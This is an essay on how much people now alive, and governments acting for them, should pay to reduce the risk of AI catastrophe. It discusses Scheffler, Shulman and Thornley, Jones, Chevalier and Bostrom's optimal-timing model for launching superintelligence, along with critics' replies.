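People want their community's language, customs and institutions to outlive them. Scheffler (2012) observes in *The Afterlife* that for some, the survival of their clan or nation matters almost as much as the survival of the people they love. Human extinction would end every community, but small ones usually face more immediate dangers. A woman whose language has 5,000 speakers, most of them old, could perhaps raise its chance of lasting another century by 1 in 100 by teaching it to children. That would help the language 100,000 times as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. AI risk makes more sense as a cause for people whose community is otherwise safe.

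The number of compatriots someone could expect to save by working on AI risk depends on their country's population. The career in the table would save about 34 American lives in expectation but only about 0.14 Estonian ones. An American and an Estonian who love their countries equally could therefore reach different conclusions. The Estonian could probably save more compatriots as a doctor or a road engineer, which would be much harder for the American.

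Patriotism can also be a reason to take risks with AI. A country that slows its own AI development for safety accepts the disadvantages alone but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so a patriot who fears a rival power may prefer to race. But extinction would kill her compatriots too, so her preference makes sense only if she thinks the risk of extinction is small, her country would build AI more safely than its rival, or losing the race would be nearly as bad as extinction.

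### Needing other people to go on

All these calculations count minutes and lives, but Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters even to people who will die before humanity ends, because much of what they do now would lose its point if humanity did not survive. He made the argument in two lectures, which he later published with critics' replies as *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death.

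He asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He thinks few would be indifferent and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have little reason to continue, because a cure may take decades to find and its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Yet cancer researchers work cheerfully now, though they know they may die before anyone finds a cure.

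Part of the horror comes from imagining the early deaths of children and friends. To exclude those deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been born for over 25 years. Everyone can live a normal lifespan, but there will be no one after them. He finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in it would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them and stop caring about them emotionally. Even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding.

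Scheffler contrasts this with how people react to the fact that everyone now alive will die. World leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it. He concludes that, in this one respect, the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival. He considers the objection that the last generation would be upset for selfish reasons, since nobody would be left to look after them in old age. But he thinks they would still see their situation as a catastrophe if robots could provide all the care.

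The conjecture is about how people would feel, and does not show that their activities would really be worth less or that they would be right to care less about them. Scheffler thinks most of us tacitly believe both of these things too. We would not expect a drug that made us falsely believe in humanity's future to restore the point of our work. He allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably still matter a good deal.

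Several critics think people shouldn't react the way Scheffler expects. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Susan Wolf replied that news of humanity's end would be unsettling at first, but that we would have no good reason not to "snap out of it" and go back to making beautiful things and helping one another. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, imagines an artist, Alice, carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. If she learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, the same visitors will still enjoy the sculpture just as much, so it is hard to see why it should be worth less. Timmerman thinks most people's projects, like Alice's, are meant for people already alive. He adds that people who had to give up projects with distant benefits could find equally meaningful ones.

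In his Boston Review review of the book, Mark Johnston criticizes the comparison between strangers and loved ones. He argues that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than those things, as with the Big Bang. Scheffler had anticipated this objection, using the example of oxygen. He answered that humanity's future also matters to us in its own right, and that we would see its loss as a *reason* to care less about other things, whereas a mineral deficiency could make us listless without giving us such a reason. But Johnston also thinks the comparison is unfair, because Scheffler describes the end of humanity vividly and the deaths of our loved ones hardly at all. Johnston imagines instead that everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour, and that you can save them only if humanity ends after they have lived out their lives. He refines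 this case because future people would greatly outnumber your friends, and admits that he does not know what he would choose, which is enough to cast doubt on Scheffler's ranking.

Johnston also worries that the argument implies nothing has ever mattered. If a life is worth living only when worthwhile lives come after it, then, since humanity will end eventually, the last people's lives will not be worth living, nor will their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston avoids this conclusion by pointing to the joy of food, music and company, which needs no future to justify it. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths, but not forever, and Johnston suggests that a few generations might be enough for a self-interested person.

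The critics seem right that much would keep its value. But a self-interested person has a stake in humanity's future if even some of her projects depend on it, as a cancer researcher's do. According to Boston Review, Wolf and Harry Frankfurt also complain that Scheffler presents a self-regarding reason as a limit to egoism, but the argument is relevant to an egoist because the reason is self-regarding.

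Applied to AI, Scheffler's argument adds most for people whom the mortality figures leave out. A 75-year-old composer who expects a catastrophe in 30 years will probably not live to see it, but she may still want people to be around to hear her music. The argument adds less for the 23-year-old, because a catastrophe in his lifetime would probably end his projects by killing him. Scheffler's scenarios also treat extinction as certain, whereas a 10% chance of it would still leave most of the reason to look for a cancer cure.

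It also doesn't make either of them better able to prevent the catastrophe. Scheffler distinguishes depending on humanity's survival from being motivated to secure it, and his arguments mainly support the dependence. He would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the last person on earth, but in that case his choice determines whether humanity survives, and the composer has no such power. If she has ten years left, and half of what makes them worth living depends on there being people after her, lowering the risk by 1 in 10 million is worth about as much to her as 16 seconds of her life.

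## What governments should pay to protect people now alive

The composer would not act for a gain of 16 seconds, but a government can add up such gains across everyone it governs. Governments already do this before requiring safer cars or cleaner power stations. Officials estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent, put a money value on preventing them, and compare that value with the rule's cost.

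To decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not a price at which any of them would agree to die. Economists estimate the value by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

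In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that could kill most of humanity. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing them even if future generations do not matter.

### A package costing $400 billion

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, a global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of them.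 The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's 10% for AI probably overstates the risk of death because, like the survey figures, it also covers outcomes in which humanity is disempowered but not killed.

Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of measures for the next decade. The government would develop prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, monitor waste water for new pathogens, strengthen arms-control treaties, keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and fund research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost below $400 billion and calculate the benefit as follows:

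1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. Multiplying by 5/9, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Officials count later benefits for less than immediate ones. If all the costs come at the start and all the benefits after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

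The package's benefit exceeds its cost by more than 50%. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share of the benefit is worth about $517 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even when the test counts only these people.

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, the Department of Transportation's $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The result is much closer under a stricter standard that some analysts apply to medical treatments, the cost per year of healthy life. If a year is worth $100,000, the package is worth about $412 billion, which barely covers its cost. At the older, often-quoted threshold of $50,000, it is worth half that and fails as a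 whole, although Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date and think many of the separate measures would still pass.

The cost is about $10 a month per American for ten years. In return, each American's chance of dying in that decade falls by about 1 in 1,800. Many people would accept that trade if they believed the estimated reduction in risk.

### How much of the package concerns AI

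The second number depends on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours and vary in everything we are unsure of. They claim the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds, and call this a low bar. This would remove about a twentieth of the risk. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, it breaks even at 0.025 percentage points.

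The judgement also covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI together, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs. Roughly $300 billion goes to pandemics and up to $10 billion to nuclear risks. The calculation therefore does not support spending hundreds of billions on AI safety. The pandemic measures can also be justified without any forecast about the end of the world. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost.

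The AI measures therefore need a separate argument. If cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion is worthwhile as long as it lowers the decade's risk by 1 in 65,000. On Ord's estimate, spread evenly over the century, AI causes about a 1% risk per decade, so the spending would have to remove only one part in 700 of that risk. That is a modest requirement for a field whose researchers say they lack basic tools. But the estimate for the whole package is not evidence that the AI measures would meet it.

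If the AI measures met that requirement, they would be worth their cost, as many public projects are, but they might not be among the best uses of $10 billion.

### Jones's model for AI alone

The economist Charles Jones makes a separate calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as that disease. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per person.

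His model has one representative person, who divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of several years, humanity may go extinct, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as spending rises. If it survives, the rest of her life is worth *V*, which she discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. She chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

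where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption. One more dollar spent on safety costs her *u*′(*c*), the satisfaction that dollar would have bought. It gains her −δ′(*x*) × β*V*, the fall in risk multiplied by the value of what she would lose. She should keep spending until the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c*, and writing *s* for the share of income she spends on safety gives

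*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is β*V* converted into years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible lower bound for effectiveness, so 1% more spending would reduce a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be justified.

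The full model replaces the guess of 0.01 with a curve. In the baseline case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. A starting risk of 0.1% is low enough to produce this result if the other baseline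 values stay the same.

In January, Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school that Jones still put the average slightly above 8% of GDP and the minimum at 1%, or more than $310 billion a year.

### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. He calculates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, more than twice that maximum, and removes only two thirds of that risk.

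The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. When Jones works out how far the risk falls, he counts ten years of spending. When he works out what people give up, he compares a single year's lost consumption with the value of their remaining lives. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the equation as dividing the value of life by ten, so the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same spending:

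| Best share of GDP to spend each year | Starting risk in Jones's version | Starting risk if all ten years' cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

With the correction and a starting risk of 1%, the best amount to spend is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile at a starting risk of about 2.4%. The best amount would also drop to zero in most of the simulated cases, since none of them has a starting risk above 2%. Jones told Gilson that a probability of 1% is enough to justify economically large action. The corrected model doesn't support that, but it does justify such action for someone who puts the risk near 10% within the decade, as some of the people quoted earlier do.

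The same correction applies to the simpler formula. It gives a total of 1.8% of one year's GDP for the whole period, or 0.18% a year if the country spreads the spending over ten years. That is still about $56 billion a year, more than 50 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI.

At a 1% risk, the formula still supports large spending while the corrected model supports none, because they make different assumptions about what the first dollars achieve. The formula's fixed effectiveness of 0.01 implies that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem do a great deal. On the corrected model's curve, they do hardly more than later ones, and $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package for the same money. The curve is probably too pessimistic about small budgets, since a sensible government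 would fund the most promising projects first. This makes the case for spending billions on AI safety much stronger than the case for spending several per cent of GDP. Neither calculation is based on data about how much spending reduces the risk.

It is also unclear whether money can buy safety without slowing AI down. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, thinks the only known way to deal with a superintelligent system is to drastically slow the improvement of AI. If he is right, the main loss is the medicine and wealth that people would get later or never. Jones had studied this trade-off in an earlier paper.

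### Does the price of a small risk apply to extinction?

All these calculations apply the price people put on small, separate risks to a disaster that would kill everyone at once. That price may hold only for small changes in risk. A worker who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk cannot pay $5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 risk, because she doesn't have $5 million. This matters little for Shulman and Thornley, because their package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 per year over the decade, which is less than the reductions economists usually ask about. It matters more for a country that might spend a sixth of its income, but Jones allows for it by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the one before.

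Lashkari raises a different worry, which is whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. On the narrow person-affecting view it more or less is, so adding up the individual values seems fair. But those values come mostly from people who expected everyone else to go on living. A miner who demands extra pay for a dangerous job is partly thinking of the children he might leave without a father. Extinction would leave nobody bereaved, but it would kill his children too, and he would surely pay more to prevent that than to protect himself. If Scheffler is right about the last generation, people would also pay something for humanity to continue after them. Shulman and Thornley add that American and British agencies have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they think the same applies to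 famine in a nuclear winter. The ordinary value therefore probably understates how much most people would want to prevent extinction.

Actual public spending suggests a lower figure. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) examines what the United States has paid for protection against asteroids, which also threaten everyone and which no country can ward off for its own citizens alone. In 2022, NASA deliberately changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates that NASA's programme halved the risk of a devastating impact, cutting the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000. She puts the cost at $3 billion, a generous estimate. In a population of 340 million, that is an expected saving of about 4,000 lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would suggest.

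At that value, the benefit of the $400 billion package falls to about $69 billion, far less than its cost. The $10 billion for AI would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk over the decade by 1 in 7,000.

The $0.75 million figure is open to doubt, partly because it treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as though it would kill every American if it hit the United States. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still low. More importantly, a wage premium reflects the extra pay workers accept for risks to themselves, while NASA's budget depends on what Congress gets round to funding. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of the larger near-earth objects but at first gave it hardly any money to do so. Chevalier suggests that the public may want more protection but find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and cites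 a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She also allows that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths. The spending figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that a government is unlikely to pay what the calculations recommend merely because someone has published them.

Other countries complicate the decision about how much to pay. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens. But if one country pays to make AI safe, everybody benefits, so Chevalier expects other countries to let the richest pay. If a rich country restricts its own AI development instead, poorer countries with more to gain from growth may take greater risks. Shulman and Thornley are more hopeful, because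 countries that all benefit could share the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but each country in a group that paid for it together could gain more than it spent.

Counting foreigners also lowers the cost per life saved. The package would cost about $2.2 million for each American life it saves in expectation. But a global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, so reducing its probability by 1 in 1,000 would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of at most $80,000 each. That is cheap by American regulators' standards, though a good malaria charity saves lives for far less.

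### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of their case. They think the best-known longtermist argument justifies far more than voters would accept. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth enormous sacrifices today. A government that acted on this might pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these projects, and it would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

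They also think going so far would gain little, because the best measures against extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure adds less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. The example is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it can't establish their claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much". That depends on how effective the measures that fail the test would be.

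Ord disagreed about the overshoot. He replied that many moral views consider it especially bad for one generation to bring humanity to an end, for instance because of what it owes to earlier ones, but need not demand limitless sacrifice to prevent it. Even someone who thinks everyone matters equally, whenever they live, can believe there are limits to what a government may force people to give up. Similarly, people who believe foreigners matter as much as compatriots seldom conclude that the state should take nearly everything its citizens own and send it abroad. Ord's own proposal was moderate. The world was spending less than 0.001% of its total income on existential risks, and he wanted it to spend at least a hundred times as much, and eventually perhaps 1%.

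Shulman and Thornley answered that they had meant only the argument from the vast number of happy lives the future could hold, and that other longtermist arguments need not overshoot. They were still concerned that those other arguments, unlike cost-benefit analysis, don't tell an official how much a measure has to reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs. On their cautious figures, a $1 billion measure must lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 650,000 to be worth its cost.

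Ord seems right that concern for the future can be moderate, and Shulman and Thornley are right that an official with a budget needs a threshold. To combine the two, Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments also count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice did this when it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Those refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, so they would fail a test that counted only citizens' own safety.

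The sum might depend heavily on how officials asked for it. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wipes out humanity. When the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, the share rose to 50%.

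## Why concern for people now alive can also favour building AI sooner

Calculations of what governments should spend on safety treat AI mainly as a danger, but it might also prevent deaths. Everyone now alive will die, and about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year without it would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Someone who cares only about people now alive would then have a reason to want it soon.

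In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how strong that reason is. His earlier papers helped to found longtermism, but here he counts only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because declining to build superintelligence would not make humanity safe.

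### Now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability *p*. Average life expectancy after the decision to launch is then (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as

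*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general formula also allows for how good life is. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, so that life expectancy is 1/*m*₀ or 1/*m*₁. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

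*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the two limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The argument does not depend on extreme longevity. At a risk of 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, launching passes this test if success would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 44.5. But the test compares launching now only with never launching, and waiting until AI can be launched more safely may be better than either.

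### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows the risk to fall while safety researchers work. Let *s* be the rate at which it falls. Waiting another year then removes about *s* × *p* of risk. It also costs each person a chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, which is *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), less a small allowance for the year she lives while waiting. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

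(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

and that is the best time to launch.

Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and an immediate launch would have a 50% chance of success, so waiting gives her about a 1.25% chance of missing a successful launch. The wait is therefore worthwhile for her. If the risk is 10%, waiting lowers it by only 1 point and gives her a more than 2% chance of missing a successful launch, so she should want the launch now. The two options are equally good for her at a risk of about 19%. If the risk starts at 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes at least a fifth of it each year.

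Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. He discounts future years by 3% a year, makes life after the launch twice as good, and lets each extra year of life count for somewhat less than the one before. These are some of the best delays in the four versions:

| Risk if launched now, and its yearly fall | All years count equally | Future years discounted | Life also twice as good | Extra years also count for less |
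|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 95%, falling by 50% | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

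The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting gains nothing.

Discounting has a large effect because most of the extra years of life lie centuries away. At 3% a year, a life of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and a life of 40 more years about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the limit in the now-or-never test drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% limit therefore depends on valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year.

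The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, since waiting postpones it. The third refinement accounts for most people's unwillingness to accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. It lengthens most of the delays, but the risk at launch is still large. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the delay is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is about 21%.

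### Too many deaths in the waiting room

These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's model overstates how many people die during a short wait. The model's death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The model has the right average remaining lifespan but spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough to have decades left.

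Using the actual death rate, with some allowance for the ageing of the present population, changes the timing considerably. In the first version of the model, where the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 7% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then roughly ten years instead of eight months. If it starts at 10%, the best wait is about four years instead of none. The 97% limit stays the same because it depends only on the average lifespans.

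### Quickly to the capability, then a short pause

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also distinguishes the years until AGI becomes possible from any deliberate pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of such a pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for another year, and then more and more slowly.

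If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, the best pause before launching it is under four months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and 4.5 years for 95%. A planner who could also shorten the wait for AGI would often do so and then pause before launch, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 20%, she would skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than she otherwise would have.

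He also considers tests that partly reveal how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

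The advice to hurry through the first stage depends on a burst of safety progress at the end, which Bostrom argues for but has no data on. It also depends on someone being able to pause at that point. A company could use up its lead over competitors to make its system safer, but Bostrom estimates present leads at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his examples. Longer pauses would require rivals or governments to cooperate. If they can't, hurrying brings the danger sooner without the pause that was meant to reduce it.

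Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent. These are only possibilities, but they matter to longtermists as much as to anyone else, since several would raise the risk of extinction.

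### Longer lives or higher incomes

Before he modelled safety spending, Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024) how much existential risk people should accept for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He describes the risk figures as made up and uses them to show what the answer depends on.

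A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year therefore costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and gains 10%. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the cost is then also 10%.

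How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If it does so slowly (logarithmic utility), they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost of the first year is 12%, so they should not use the AI at all. In a version where extra money loses its value faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. Even infinite wealth would not justify much more risk in this version, because the good that money can do them is limited.

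Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large existential risks can become worth taking, even for people who discount the future very little. Extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away, and their value diminishes more slowly than the value of extra consumption. The case for building AI sooner therefore depends much more on whether it will extend lives than on whether it will make people rich.

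### Who gains from haste

The best launch date for an individual can differ from the best date for the average person. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, people die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, so waiting another year adds nothing to a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. She should want to wait if doing so makes the launch even slightly safer. But if the launch carries a 10% risk, a man with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should want to wait only if that would remove about 9 percentage points of the launch risk, or nearly all of it.

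Many people think that benefits to the worst off should count for more, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching AI earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Jones's model likewise implies that people with low incomes would accept larger risks for higher living standards.

This depends on who counts as badly off. If people have had a full life by about 70 and further years add little, the young have the stronger claim and the best date for building AI is later. Bostrom disagrees. He thinks a life seems complete by old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loss. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

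Bostrom's argument for building AI sooner also requires rejuvenation therapies to reach the people it is meant to help. He leaves aside which countries and people would gain most from AI. A farm worker who never gets the therapies still faces the full risk of extinction, so waiting might be better for her.

### Doubts about the medicine

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that AI might not be the only route to longer lives. Specialised AI tools, better-organised research or preserving bodies at low temperatures might save many of the same people without risking everyone. Bostrom agreed that progress in any of these would make a longer wait worthwhile, but said that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. In an example from his paper, if doctors were about to slow age-related decline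 by 90% without AGI, the best plan might be to launch AGI in 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than would die in ten years at today's rates.

One reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and he said that people opposed to AI often imply the opposite. He added that in his fuller models, even a lifespan of a billion years would not always make an immediate launch best.

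The models also contain no outcome worse than death. Another reader feared that even if launching the AI killed nobody, a few powerful people would control it and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such an outcome would lower the risk worth taking.

### Children, and a world that goes on

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom measures years of healthy life and ignores most of what existing people want. Many of them want their children to live happily, or the world not to end. Concern for people now alive includes concern for these wishes, so a calculation that leaves them out covers only part of it.

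Bostrom answered that love for the young and love for the old roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch to protect her grandchildren, and they might want an earlier one to save her. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. If Scheffler is right that people's lives would lose much of their point without successors, even someone who counts only existing people should give that wish weight. Bostrom conceded that this wish belongs in an analysis of existential risk that he had set aside for later.

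One reader rebuilt the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Each person can still expect to live about 1,000 more years. A fairly small concern for later generations is therefore enough to remove most of the case for haste, at least where safety work makes steady progress.

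The commenter habryka thought this discredited the approach, because any earlier generation could have used it to justify risking humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. The simple model does imply this, since a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 that each person would give up. Someone who finds that gamble monstrous probably cares about more than the lifespans of people now alive.

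### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, shares these doubts and adds two complaints. The first is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence about what people would accept. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a surgeon can explain the odds and leave the choice to the patient. But with superintelligence, a few companies and governments would be choosing for billions of people, some of whom would refuse.

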